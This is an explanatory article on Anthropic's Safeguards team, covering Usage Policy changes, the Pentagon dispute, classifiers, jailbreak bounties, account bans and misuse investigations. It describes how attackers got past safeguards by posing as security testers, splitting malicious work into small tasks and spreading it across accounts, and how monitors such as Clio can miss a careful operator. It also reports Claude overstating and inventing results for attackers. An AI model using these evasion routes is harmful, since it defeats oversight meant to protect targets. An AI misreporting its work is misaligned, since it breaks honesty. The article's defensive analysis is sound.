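# Anthropic's "Building Safeguards for Claude" (August 2025): How Its Safeguards Team Works Against Misuse

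## The August 2025 post and the Usage Policy behind it

Anthropic is an American artificial intelligence company that develops and sells Claude, a family of language models. People use Claude in Anthropic's own apps, through an interface for software developers (the API), and inside products that other companies build on it. Some users want help with fraud, hacking, propaganda or weapons, and Anthropic's Safeguards team works to stop them. The team writes the rules on what people may use Claude for, detects violations, acts against the accounts responsible and investigates serious cases.

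*Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), posted on 12 August, is Anthropic's own description of its Safeguards team's work. The team draws its staff from policy, enforcement, product, data science, engineering and threat intelligence, which is the study of who misuses a system and how. Anthropic lists five activities: developing policies, influencing how models learn to behave, testing for harmful outputs, enforcing the policies in real time, and identifying new kinds of misuse and attack. The order roughly follows the life of a model, from before training to after release. The post is short, doubles as a recruitment notice and contains almost no figures, so it explains what the team does but gives much less information about how well the team does it.

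Much of the enforcement work is older than the post. In an earlier statement for the UK government, Anthropic described a dedicated enforcement team, metrics on users who broke its rules, and thresholds that triggered automated action. Human reviewers handled borderline cases and audited the classifiers, the models that detect whether a text breaks a rule. Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023), the earliest version in the policy's published history, already provided for warnings to customers. The policy still named a "Trust and Safety Team" as the enforcer in June 2024, but the current version names the Safeguards Team.

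### How the team makes a rule

One of the team's two aids for writing rules is the Unified Harm Framework, which lists five kinds of harm that Claude's use might cause: physical, psychological, economic, societal, and harm to individual autonomy. When drafting a rule or an enforcement procedure, the team considers these harms together with the likelihood and scale of the misuse. The post contains no worked example, but a good one would be software that secretly tracks a former partner's phone. The economic harm is small and the societal harm is debatable, but the software clearly puts the former partner in physical danger, causes fear, and reduces their autonomy. Someone counting only injuries and money could easily miss the fear and the loss of autonomy.

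Anthropic describes the framework as a "structured lens" and says explicitly that it is not a formal grading system. A grading system would have weights and a threshold, so outsiders could rerun it and ask why one use fell above the threshold and another below. The framework instead lists considerations and leaves the decision to the team's judgment. This is probably an honest account of how most such rules are made, but it also means that nobody can derive the Usage Policy from the framework or show that the team has applied the framework inconsistently.

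In policy vulnerability testing, outside specialists in fields such as terrorism, radicalization, child safety and mental health identify their concerns. The team then gives Claude difficult prompts on those subjects and checks the answers against the existing rules. A bad answer may point to a problem with the policy, training or detection, and the team uses the findings in its work on all three.

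Anthropic's example is the 2024 US election, when the team worked with the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation, to test when Claude might give outdated information. Language models learn from text collected up to a certain date, and voting rules and deadlines can change after that. The team then added a banner to Claude.ai, the consumer app, that pointed people with election questions to authoritative sources such as TurboVote, a voter information service. According to Anthropic's *Preparing for global elections in 2024*, users in the European Union got a similar pop-up that May, with a link to the European Parliament's elections site.

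The case is a slightly odd choice for promoting policy testing. The problem was outdated information, which is a product fault rather than misuse, and Anthropic responded by adding a banner without changing any rules. People using Claude through another company's product would not have seen the banner. The example shows that outside advice can lead to a fix, but the size of the benefit is unknown because Anthropic does not report how often Claude's answers were out of date or how many people followed the link.

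### Training and tests before release

Some of the rules reach Claude through training. Fine-tuning teams adjust a model's behavior after its basic training, and Safeguards staff discuss with them which requests Claude should decline and which sensitive ones it should handle with care. When tests or monitoring turn up harmful outputs, the teams can change the reward models that score answers during training. They can also change the system prompt of a model already in use, which is the set of instructions the model receives before the user's first message.

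Self-harm shows why the team wants models to do more than refuse. Someone who writes about suicide may need a careful answer, and a flat refusal could leave them worse off. Anthropic took advice from ThroughLine, an online crisis-support organization, on where and how a model should respond, and passed it to the training team. Again, the post describes the consultation but doesn't compare the model's responses before and after it.

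Anthropic runs three kinds of evaluation before releasing a model. Safety evaluations test whether Claude follows the Usage Policy, using clear violations, ambiguous requests and long conversations. Claude models grade the answers and people check the grading. This is a sensible way to save human effort, but if the grader and the graded model share a blind spot, errors could go unnoticed in answers that no person checks. Risk assessments cover cyberattacks, high-yield explosives, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For these, Anthropic works with government bodies and private companies to measure "uplift", meaning how much more a malicious person could do with the model than without it.

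Bias evaluations compare Claude's answers to prompts from opposing political sides, and check whether mentioning someone's gender, race or religion skews answers on topics such as jobs or healthcare. Outsiders can repeat these evaluations more easily than the other tests. In its 2026 *Election safeguards update*, Anthropic reported political even-handedness scores of 95% for Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6, and published the method and dataset. Anthropic publishes results of the wider testing in system cards, the reports that accompany each new model family.

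The post's most convincing example concerns the computer-use tool, which lets Claude operate a computer on a user's behalf. Tests showed that the tool could help people produce and distribute spam. Before launch, the team responded with new detection methods and an option to turn the tool off for accounts that showed signs of misuse, and also added protections against prompt injection, in which text planted on a web page or in a document hijacks the model.

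### The Usage Policy, 2024 to 2026

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has three tiers. The Universal Usage Standards are fifteen sections of prohibitions that apply to everyone, on topics from child safety to fraud. The High-risk Use Case Requirements allow certain uses on conditions, mainly review by a qualified person and disclosure that AI was involved. The Additional Use Case Guidelines cover particular kinds of product. For example, a consumer chatbot must disclose that it is an AI, and anyone who deploys an agent (a system that takes actions by itself) is responsible for what it does.

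The policy changes often, so its date matters. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, counted five versions since September 2023. Anthropic announced one of them on 15 August 2025, three days after the Safeguards post, and it took effect that September. The latest took effect on 12 November 2026. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of the changes in that version as clarifications. Cornelißen (2026), in *Claudes neue Usage Policy*, a German guide for product teams, warns that once a rule is expressly in the text, a customer or a legal department can hold a company to it. A new ban on sustained and needless cruelty toward the models drew the headlines, but Cornelißen considers it the least important change for companies that build on Claude.

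**Cyber misuse.** Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (June 2024) had no separate section on hacking. It covered unauthorized access under privacy and identity, and malware in a line about fraud. The September 2025 version added a section that barred users from exploiting security vulnerabilities, creating malware or building tools for denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm a system with traffic, according to Tech Edition's *Anthropic updates AI rules to address rising safety concerns*. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) attributed the change to the growing power of agents, including the company's own. The new section tightened the rule mainly by adding detail, because the 2024 wording already covered most break-ins.

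The 2026 section explicitly exempts security work that the system's owner has authorized or that falls within a bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders to report flaws. Professionals whose legitimate work triggers the automatic blocks can apply to a Cyber Verification Program for adjusted access. These provisions modestly loosen the rules for defenders, though the ban on attacking other people's systems remains.

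Anthropic's 2024 Usage Policy had one broad line against producing, designing, marketing or distributing weapons and other systems meant to harm people. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy*, a page from a service that tracks such documents, preserves the September 2025 version. That version added delivery processes and the evasion of regulatory controls, and it named biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. It no longer mentioned marketing or distribution, which on paper made an arms dealer's lawful advertising easier to defend. In 2026 Anthropic spelled out targeting and fire-control software, the arming of drones, and changes that make a pathogen more lethal or transmissible. A strict reader could have found most of this in the older wording, but someone writing targeting code can no longer argue that code is not a weapon.

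**Surveillance.** The 2025 changes tightened some rules and loosened others. Under the 2024 rules, nobody could use Claude to track a person's location, emotional state or communications without consent. Police could use it only for back-office tasks and for data analysis in cases such as missing persons. Anthropic rewrote this passage in 2025 because the exceptions confused people, and maintained that the permitted uses stayed the same. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump’s America* relayed a report by the news site Semafor that law enforcement agencies felt stifled by the restrictions.

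The 2024 text barred the use of Claude for police work apart from listed exceptions, while the 2026 text allows it apart from a broad list of prohibitions. Claude may not make or even suggest decisions to investigate, arrest, charge or sentence anyone. The tracking rule now also covers online activity, personal associations, the analysis of data collected earlier, and building tools for such work. However, Anthropic used to prohibit scoring people for trustworthiness outright, and now prohibits it only "without notification or their consent". The new text omits the 2024 permission for missing-person searches, which may be an oversight.

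In 2024 Anthropic listed seven high-risk fields, including law, healthcare, insurance and employment, in which a bad answer could seriously damage someone's life. Businesses had to have a qualified professional review the advice or decision first, and they had to disclose their use of AI. The 2025 update limited these requirements to consumer-facing outputs and excluded dealings between businesses. Anthropic called this a clarification, which is accurate for advice, since the 2024 text already required review only for material for the public and decisions about individuals. The change looks more like a loosening for decisions, because software that ranks job applicants for an employer is a business-to-business product even though its rankings determine who gets an interview.

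The 2026 version closes that gap. Anthropic now names eleven areas, including screening job candidates, and applies the requirements to anyone who uses Claude to make recommendations in those areas. The reviewer must have the authority to change the result, and the person affected must be told that AI was involved. New rules cover hardware that Claude controls without human approval, such as vehicles, industrial machinery and devices that administer drugs. A qualified person must be able to stop the equipment at any time, and the equipment or a controller independent of the model must enforce the safety limits.

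Two changes loosened the rules. Automatically published journalism, one of the original seven fields, is no longer on the list. And where the law allows, a business may act without human review on some decisions that are wholly in a person's favor, such as paying an insurance claim.

Another change affects every user. Earlier versions let Anthropic act when it "learned" of a violation. Since November, as Rijo points out, Anthropic has needed only to suspect one, although the new text also adds warnings as a possible response.

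### Political persuasion

Anthropic has loosened its rules most on elections. The June 2024 policy banned using Claude to promote a candidate, a party or a position, or to lobby officials, so even an honest leaflet for a school-board candidate broke the rules. Anthropic later said it chose the broad ban because the effects of AI-generated content on democratic processes were unknown. Users had told the company that the ban also hindered policy research, civic education and political writing.

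From September 2025, Anthropic allowed the leaflet as long as it was not deceptive. It still banned "personalized vote or campaign targeting based on individual profiles or data", as quoted by Rijo, but dropped that ban too in November 2026. The new version has a section on deceptive campaigns, which covers fake personas, hidden sponsors, networks of supposedly independent websites, and the planting of misleading material for search engines and AI systems to pick up. Anthropic said it had already prohibited such activity in rules scattered across several sections, and that it consolidated them after its September 2026 threat report documented propaganda offices and commercial firms using Claude to run fake accounts and news sites.

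Suppose a campaign wants to use its voter database to write each voter a different letter, truthful and openly signed. In 2024 the ban on campaigning ruled this out, and in 2025 the ban on targeting did. The 2026 text has no rule against the practice itself, as long as the campaign obtained the data properly and does not hide the artificial origin of automated messages. By contrast, *Political campaigning restrictions*, from ChatGPT's maker OpenAI, restricts individualized campaign messages even when a person reviews each one before it goes out.

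The argument for Anthropic's position is that honest persuasion is an ordinary part of politics, and that a rule against deception targets what is wrong with a fake campaign. But the conversation often contains no sign of deception. A request for fifty letters to a newspaper in fifty different voices looks the same whether fifty residents or one agency will sign them. Enforcing the new rule, unlike enforcing the old ban, therefore requires knowing who is behind a request. Another concern is that individually tailored messages could sway voters without any false statements, which a rule about deception does not cover.

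Figures from Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) suggest that violations are rare in ordinary chats. The company analyzed 250,000 conversations from one week. About 0.51% of US conversations on Claude.ai concerned elections or voting, and about 0.002% contained requests that broke the election rules. In the full sample, 0.002% would be five conversations, too few for a precise estimate. The US figures also describe the consumer app. A propaganda firm working through the API, or through a few busy accounts, would barely show up in this count.

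### The dispute with the Pentagon

The other hard case is government customers, to whom the public rules may not fully apply. The 2024 and 2026 versions of the policy contain the same clause, which allows Anthropic to tailor its restrictions for certain government customers if it judges that the contract and its safeguards sufficiently limit the potential harm. A military customer needs this clause because the public policy forbids weapons design and battlefield management. The most important rules for that customer are then set in a negotiated contract rather than in a policy anyone can read.

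Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). It relaxed its terms for national security work but still barred autonomous lethal warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The arrangement then broke down quickly, according to the timeline in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which follows the court's opinion. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told the department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept such a term. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk, and three days later the department ordered Anthropic's products removed within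 180 days.

The Pentagon held that it should be able to use Claude for every lawful purpose, with the limits left to law, while Anthropic wanted assurances on two uses regardless of what the law permitted. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, reported for the Associated Press that the US Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit sided with the Pentagon by two votes to one on 25 September 2026. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to keep it from performing functions the department considered authorized. The August 2025 post treats influence over a model's training as a safeguard, but that influence also gives a customer that rejects the rules a reason not to depend on the supplier.

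The ruling allows the Pentagon to keep removing Claude from its systems and to bar its use in defense work. It covers only one of the two legal designations the government had relied on. In August a federal judge in California found the other unlawful, holding that the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for criticizing its views on the use of AI. After the September ruling, Anthropic's spokesperson said the company disagreed and was considering further review. Two weeks later Anthropic published its new Usage Policy, which had more detailed rules on weapons and surveillance but left the clause on government contracts unchanged.

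## How classifiers and account bans enforce the rules

Suppose someone on Claude.ai asks for two hundred versions of a text message claiming that a parcel is stuck at customs until the recipient pays a small fee. This is a common fraud, but a company might ask for something similar to train its staff to spot scams. Several classifiers check the conversation at the same time, each for one type of violation, though most user messages trigger none of them.

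If a classifier flags the message, the system can add instructions to Claude's system prompt mid-conversation. Anthropic calls this response steering and gives suspected spam and malware as examples. Claude might then explain how parcel fraud works without writing the two hundred texts. In a narrow set of cases, the system stops Claude from replying at all. Steering is milder, because the fraud trainer still gets an answer after a mistaken flag, though a more guarded one. But Anthropic does not mention telling users about the added instructions, so the trainer may never learn why Claude was unhelpful.

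Flags can also lead Anthropic to warn the user or, in severe cases, close the account. It uses automated systems and human reviewers to look for patterns of violations. On its help pages, Anthropic lists repeated violations of the Usage Policy as a reason for a ban but does not say how many it takes. Anthropic bases warnings to API customers on thresholds of violations across the whole account, so a company whose app has thousands of users could receive a warning because of a handful of them.

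The classifiers are Claude models, either prompted or fine-tuned. A prompted classifier is an ordinary model given written instructions about what counts as a violation, so staff can change it by rewriting the instructions. A fine-tuned classifier has had extra training on examples of violations and harmless text. It takes longer to build, but a small model trained for one judgment can be cheaper to run than a large general one. Running costs matter because the classifiers have to process trillions of tokens, the word fragments that make up a model's input and output.

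When a user uploads an image, hash matching computes a digital fingerprint of it, called a hash, and looks for that hash in databases of known child sexual abuse material. It does not interpret what the image shows. A match is much stronger evidence than a classifier's flag because someone has already identified the original image as illegal. But the method cannot find abuse images that are not already in the databases, and Anthropic describes using it only on its own products.

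### The stricter layer for weapons of mass destruction

In May 2025 Anthropic added stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 against misuse for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes the main threat as someone with a basic scientific education who needs dozens of answers over weeks or months. Such a person would probably need a universal jailbreak, a prompting method that gets past a model's safeguards on most questions in a field. Anthropic aimed to make these jailbreaks hard to find and to fix them quickly.

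Some classifiers block dangerous material as Claude produces it. The Safeguards team said in a recruitment post, *come work on dangerous capability mitigations at Anthropic*, that it ran these checks on every turn of an Opus conversation. More powerful classifiers examine conversations afterwards, when speed matters less. Anthropic also pays outsiders up to $26,000 for reporting a universal jailbreak, and hires contractors to look for others on public forums and black markets.

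Some customers need the blocked answers for legitimate work, such as developing a vaccine. Anthropic lets them use models without the real-time blocks after staff have checked that the organization is genuine, follows Anthropic's policies and has good information security. It still monitors how these customers use Claude and watches for leaks of their access keys.

In Anthropic's tests before release, the new classifiers blocked all the prompts or answers from an internal trial on planning a biological attack, 72.3% of those from a virology test and 64.6% of those from a wider test of hazardous knowledge. Anthropic did not aim for 100% on the last two, which leave out the most dangerous questions. The classifiers also blocked 99.7% of 10,000 prompts or answers based on known jailbreaks, although all of these came from 25 biology questions.

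Anthropic also tested how quickly it could respond to new attacks. Engineers could train a new classifier in 30 to 40 minutes, and training on variations of earlier attacks cut the success rate of later ones from 11% to 0.53%. This training also raised the rate of wrongful flags on a set of harmless graduate-level biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%.

Anthropic expected a publicly known, highly effective universal jailbreak to be available on no more than one day in every five to ten, or up to 73 days a year. It also acknowledged that protection is weaker against people who need only a little help from a model. On this evidence, the layer makes a long weapons project considerably harder but cannot guarantee that Claude will never give a dangerous answer.

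### Constitutional Classifiers and their successor

Anthropic calls the blocking models Constitutional Classifiers. The "constitution" is a set of written rules about what is allowed. The rules allow college chemistry homework, for instance, but not making the most tightly controlled chemical weapons agents. A language model uses these rules to generate the training examples.

Anthropic published the first results in January 2025. According to *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first generation of classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It also raised refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. In a later public challenge, 339 people got past the classifiers on the first of eight questions about chemical weapons, but only four did so on all eight. Those four took about 50 hours on average.

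The latest published successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026), made two main changes. The first generation examined questions and answers separately, whereas the new "exchange" classifier evaluates each part of an answer together with the question. The new system also works in two stages. A check that uses little compute covers all traffic, and only suspicious exchanges go on to a second check that uses more.

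The check that uses little compute is a linear probe, which reuses activations, the large sets of internal numbers Claude computes as it writes. The probe calculates p = σ(w·a + b), where a is the activations, w is the weights learned in training, and b is a constant. The function σ turns w·a + b into the probability that the exchange is harmful. During training, the researchers averaged the scores over neighboring tokens so that a single alarming word would not mark a whole answer as harmful. The probe can be oversensitive because its flags lead only to a closer look.

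The researchers paid testers to attack each version. They recorded a "high-risk vulnerability" when a single method produced answers to more than five of eight test questions, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 attempts | Computing cost (exchange classifier = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | about 67 |
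| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 100 |
| Two stages, small classifier first | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | about 19 |
| Two stages, probe first (final system) | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | less than 2.5 |

The extra computing required has clearly fallen, to roughly 1% for the final system, according to Anthropic. The gain in security is less certain. At the previous generation's rate, testers would have found between three and four vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 attempts, and would have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The bounties and questions also changed between some of the tests. No tester found a universal jailbreak for the final system. Experts outside the bounty program found some for the version in the third row, but only with substantial effort and automated tools.

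Wrongful refusals also fell, from 0.38% to 0.05% of requests, or one in 2,000. Cunningham and colleagues measured this by running the system on real traffic in "shadow" mode, which recorded flags without blocking anything. That figure includes any correct flags, so the rate of wrongful ones is at most 0.05%.

Even with an average this low, a few professions can be heavily affected, since a biologist is far more likely to trigger a weapons classifier than someone asking for recipes. The problem came up again in July 2026, when Anthropic brought back its model Claude Fable 5 with a new classifier and Montti (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards*, warned of possible false positives. In August, Anthropic adjusted the model's biology safeguards and said that the system now downgraded its service on biology questions 85% less often, according to the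 Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Anthropic优化Claude Fable 5模型生物安全机制，减少85%误拦截* (2026). Fable 5 still restricted professional biological research and drug development. The reduction suggests that many of the earlier interventions were unnecessary, but it doesn't show whether the adjusted classifier misses dangerous requests more often.

### Why most flags can be wrong

When violations are rare, even an accurate classifier can produce mostly false alarms. In Anthropic's October 2026 election study, 0.002% of conversations, or 20 in a million, contained rule-breaking requests. EconoTimes' *Claude Will Add State-Based Voting Answers and Official Results* (2026) describes the sample as random US consumer conversations on Claude.ai from 21 to 27 September, so the percentage is of all such conversations, including those about recipes and homework.

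A classifier that caught all 20 and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the other 999,980 conversations, an error rate invented for this example, would raise about 1,000 false alarms. Only 20 of its roughly 1,020 flags, or about 2%, would be correct.

A larger share of flags would be correct if the classifier examined only conversations about elections or voting, which made up 0.51% of the total, or 5,100 in a million. If those included all 20 violations, the same error rate would produce about five false alarms, and 80% of flags would be correct. But the classifier would probably make more mistakes on these conversations, because harmless election talk resembles prohibited election talk more than a recipe does. At an error rate of 1%, 28% of flags would be correct. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that more than 5% of US Claude.ai conversations on Election Day were about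 elections or voting, ten times the September share, while misuse remained rare. Ten times as much harmless election talk would produce roughly ten times as many false alarms, which would lower the share of correct flags.

This makes a single flag weak grounds for a ban. At the invented rate of 0.1%, a harmless user who has 100 conversations has almost a 10% chance of at least one flag. The chance of at least three would be about one in 7,000 if the errors were independent, but they usually aren't. If a toxicologist asks about poisons every week, a classifier that wrongly flags the first question will probably flag the next. Repeated flags may therefore come from the same mistake, so someone needs to read the conversations before closing the account. This review matters more now that the Usage Policy allows Anthropic to act on suspicion.

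### Child-safety reports

Hash matching largely avoids this problem, because it looks for known images. Anthropic reports what it finds to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearinghouse for such material. It reported 421 pieces of content in the second half of 2024, 613 in the first half of 2025 and 5,005 in the second half. The figure for the first half of 2026, 15,079, is not directly comparable because it counts reports, and one report can cover several pieces of content.

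Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) breaks down the latest total. Hash matching produced 12,614 reports, and a classifier for previously unknown images produced 2,018. Another 193 concerned grooming, trafficking or similar dangers to a child. These add up to 14,825, which leaves 254 reports unexplained. The classifier is a recent addition, but it cannot account for most of the growth since early 2025, because hash matches alone now far exceed the old totals. The increase could reflect more users, more uploads or larger databases, so it does not show how common such material is on Claude.

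### Bans and appeals

Starting with *Platform Security* (2025), Anthropic has published the number of accounts it banned in each of four half-years. The percentages in the table are calculated from Anthropic's rounded figures.

| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Successful appeals | Appeals as share of bans | Successful share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4% |
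| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 11% |

In early 2026, 11% of appeals against bans succeeded, but the share of all bans that were mistakes could be different because few people appealed. Spammers may open new accounts instead of appealing, and innocent users may give up or switch to another chatbot. If every unappealed ban was correct, 0.4% of all bans were mistakes. If unappealed bans were wrong as often as appealed ones, Anthropic wrongly banned about 1.2 million accounts. The published figures are not enough to determine which estimate is closer.

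The figures also cover more than the classifiers' work. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) listed only Usage Policy violations as grounds for a ban. By January 2026, Anthropic had added breaches of its terms of service and of its rules on supported regions. Someone banned for opening an account in China, where Anthropic does not offer Claude, may never have sent a harmful message.

Anthropic published the figures without explaining why bans rose almost eightfold in early 2026. The new grounds for bans cannot fully explain the increase, because the company had already listed them alongside the late 2025 total. Possible causes include more users, stricter location checks and a wave of fake accounts. Fake accounts seem unlikely to explain the whole increase, since their owners would rarely appeal and the share of bans appealed hardly changed. Successful appeals rose about 25-fold,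 so Anthropic either made many more mistakes or became more willing to correct them.

Enforcement also costs the company money. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026) reports that Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its revenue from January to September 2026 came from customers who broke its rules, and that it warned investors that tighter restrictions could slow its growth. The number of accounts doesn't show this share of revenue, because one large customer may bring in more revenue than a million throwaway accounts.

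### Complaints from banned users

Banned users can log in to Claude.ai and fill out an appeal form, and Anthropic says its Safeguards team "can further investigate". The company gives no deadline and warns that replies are slower than normal because of a recent launch and more email. The number of appeals makes delays plausible. The 398,000 appeals in early 2026 average about 2,200 a day, and if each took ten minutes, reviewing them would take almost 370 hours of work every day.

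No AI Lockout, a student-led campaign, began after Anthropic banned the paid account of one student's father. The notice mentioned suspicious signals and the Usage Policy but didn't say what he had done. He waited three to four weeks and sent several follow-up emails, but no person answered. The final reply said the account would not be restored because of a policy violation, again without naming the rule. This is one family's version of events, and it cannot show whether the ban was justified. The family also says he had no way to export his conversations. Anthropic now says banned users can export their data themselves, although it may limit what they can export depending on the violation.

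Naming the section of the policy in a notice would give an innocent user something to answer in an appeal, which is otherwise mostly guesswork. A detailed explanation could teach fraudsters what to avoid next time, which is a reason to keep notices vague, but naming the section would reveal little about how detection works.

The Moscow Times' *Пользователи ИИ от Claude в России пожаловались на блокировку аккаунтов* (2026) reported that users in Russia received similar notices in October 2026. One of them had paid $200 a month for more than a year. Later that month, Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) reported complaints from people who lost their accounts after proving their identity with Russian documents. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) reported that one of them was a paying subscriber in New Zealand.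 Anthropic said it uses identity checks for security and compliance, but it had not publicly addressed these complaints or confirmed that nationality was the cause.

Anthropic's stated rules concern where users are and who controls a company, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) explains. A Russian passport does not show that its holder is in Russia. Among people who verified with Chinese passports, some say they lost their accounts and others say they kept them. The bans may have rested on other evidence, such as earlier logins from an unsupported country, but the subscriber in New Zealand cannot tell from a notice that mentions only suspicious signals.

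## How the team finds and reports serious misuse

Suppose a public relations agency wants a planned bypass to look popular. It invents sixty residents of the town and has Claude write their comments for the local newspaper's website. In one request, the agency asks for a few lines from a retired bus driver who is tired of trucks outside the school, and in the next it asks for a young mother's reply to him. Over two weeks, the agency uses its account to request 900 comments, all in favor of the bypass. It also keeps a list of what each resident has said to keep the comments consistent.

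Almost any of these messages could come from a real resident who wants help with wording. A classifier might reasonably give each a 1% chance of breaking the rules, and the average of 900 such scores is still 1%. The evidence against the agency is that one account is writing for sixty people who all agree.

Anthropic has found real operations like this. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Kenyan account that had Claude write political posts in batches of exactly 50, written to look like spontaneous comments from ordinary people. A Russian purchasing manager tried to get around European export controls through price requests and supplier searches that Anthropic called "individually mundane". In an Iranian case, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but the safeguards worked less consistently once the user split the work into small tasks across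 later sessions.

To find patterns of misuse, the Safeguards team uses summaries of individual accounts, investigations by its threat intelligence staff, and an insights tool that covers traffic as a whole.

### Looking beyond single messages

Anthropic calls the insights tool Clio, short for "Claude insights and observations", and published a paper about it in December 2024. A model writes a short description of each conversation, such as what the user asked for, and leaves out names and other personal details. Clio then groups similar descriptions into clusters and summarizes each cluster. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from Clio-style output, describes two further protections. Clio drops clusters with too few conversations (fewer than 50, for example) or too few users. A model then audits each summary and grades it from 1 (contains names or locations) to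 5 (contains only general details).

*Clio* (2024) describes the resulting privacy protection as high, though the protection depends on one model removing personal details and another noticing any that remain. It also makes the bypass agency harder to find. If no other customer makes similar requests, Clio may drop the cluster because it has too few users. If thousands of real residents ask for help with comments about roads, the agency's 900 requests will be lost among theirs. Clio is therefore better at showing the kinds of use and roughly how common they are than at catching one careful operator. It has still led investigators to individuals, including a Russian-speaking malware developer, according to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025).

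Hierarchical summarization is a way to examine one account in more depth. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues described the method in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (February 2025). They developed it for the computer-use tool, where a request to click a button on a website could be part of a software test or part of a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks.

A model first summarizes each interaction, which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, in a few hundred tokens. The summary records what the user wanted and what happened as a result. Hundreds of summaries fit into a single prompt, so a model can read them together and write a report on the account, citing typical interactions for a person to check. The model also assigns the account to a harm tier, which helps staff decide which reports to read. A handful of these reports would cover the agency's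 900 requests, and staff would find it hard to overlook "comments in the names of sixty residents."

The instructions list known harms but also tell the model to flag anything else that is clearly harmful. The system flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which were not on the list. Sumers and colleagues had seen no misuse of the computer-use tool worse than a limited amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces, apart from activity by known testers.

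Safeguards staff compared a sample of the single-interaction summaries with the originals. They rated 96% of the summaries accurate enough to judge harm and 98% complete enough. For the account reports, the team measured precision (the share of flagged accounts that really were harmful) and recall (the share of harmful accounts that the system flagged), but published neither figure. The recall figure would be hard to trust because reviewers read the report first and opened the original prompts only if it looked suspicious, so they would rarely have discovered misuse that the report left out.

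Another limit is that the team usually summarizes one user at a time, and the agency could spread its work over thirty accounts. One producer of fake news in Bangladesh used 29. Threat intelligence staff try to connect such accounts. According to Anthropic, they compare signs of abuse, such as a sudden jump in activity, with an account's typical use. They also check activity on Claude against industry reports and other outside data, and watch social media, messaging platforms and hacker forums. If the newspaper noticed that its sixty commenters had all registered in the same week, and it published their names, investigators could search for them.

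### One investigation from start to finish

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page divides the work into six steps: detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt, strengthen and share. The best-documented example is the spying operation described in Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025).

The team detected the operation in mid-September 2025. The operators had picked about thirty targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. They told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defenses. They also split the operation into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate on its own. The deception worked for a while, but the sustained activity eventually led the team to detect it.

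Investigators spent the next ten days working out how far the operation extended. They concluded that Claude had done 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. The team confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. It also found that Claude had often overstated its results to the attackers and sometimes made them up, for example by reporting passwords that didn't work. The investigators had so much data that they used Claude to help analyze it.

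Anthropic attributed the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labeled GTG-1002. Anthropic banned accounts as it found them, informed affected organizations where appropriate, and worked with the authorities. It then improved its classifiers for cyber misuse and began prototyping a system to detect autonomous attacks early. It published its report in November. The investigation took ten days, but Anthropic does not say when the operation began, so it is unclear how long the group had been using Claude.

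The team sometimes depends on outsiders for the first clue. A tip from OpenAI led it to the Kenyan account, and the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner alerted it to a pro-Russian radio operation in the Central African Republic. The team also can't always be sure who is behind an account. Anthropic had only low confidence that a user who tracked and tried to recruit Uyghurs in Syria was a contractor for Chinese state security.

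A ban may come too late to stop the harm. One consultant used Claude to build a phone-surveillance platform for Mali's intelligence service, designed to cover about 25 million SIM cards. The platform runs on the customer's own computers with a different model, so banning the consultant stopped further development with Claude but not the surveillance. Banned users may also return. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the accounts behind a service that gave researchers in unsupported regions covert access to Claude, and Anthropic reports that the operator was back within days.

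### The threat reports and the changes that followed

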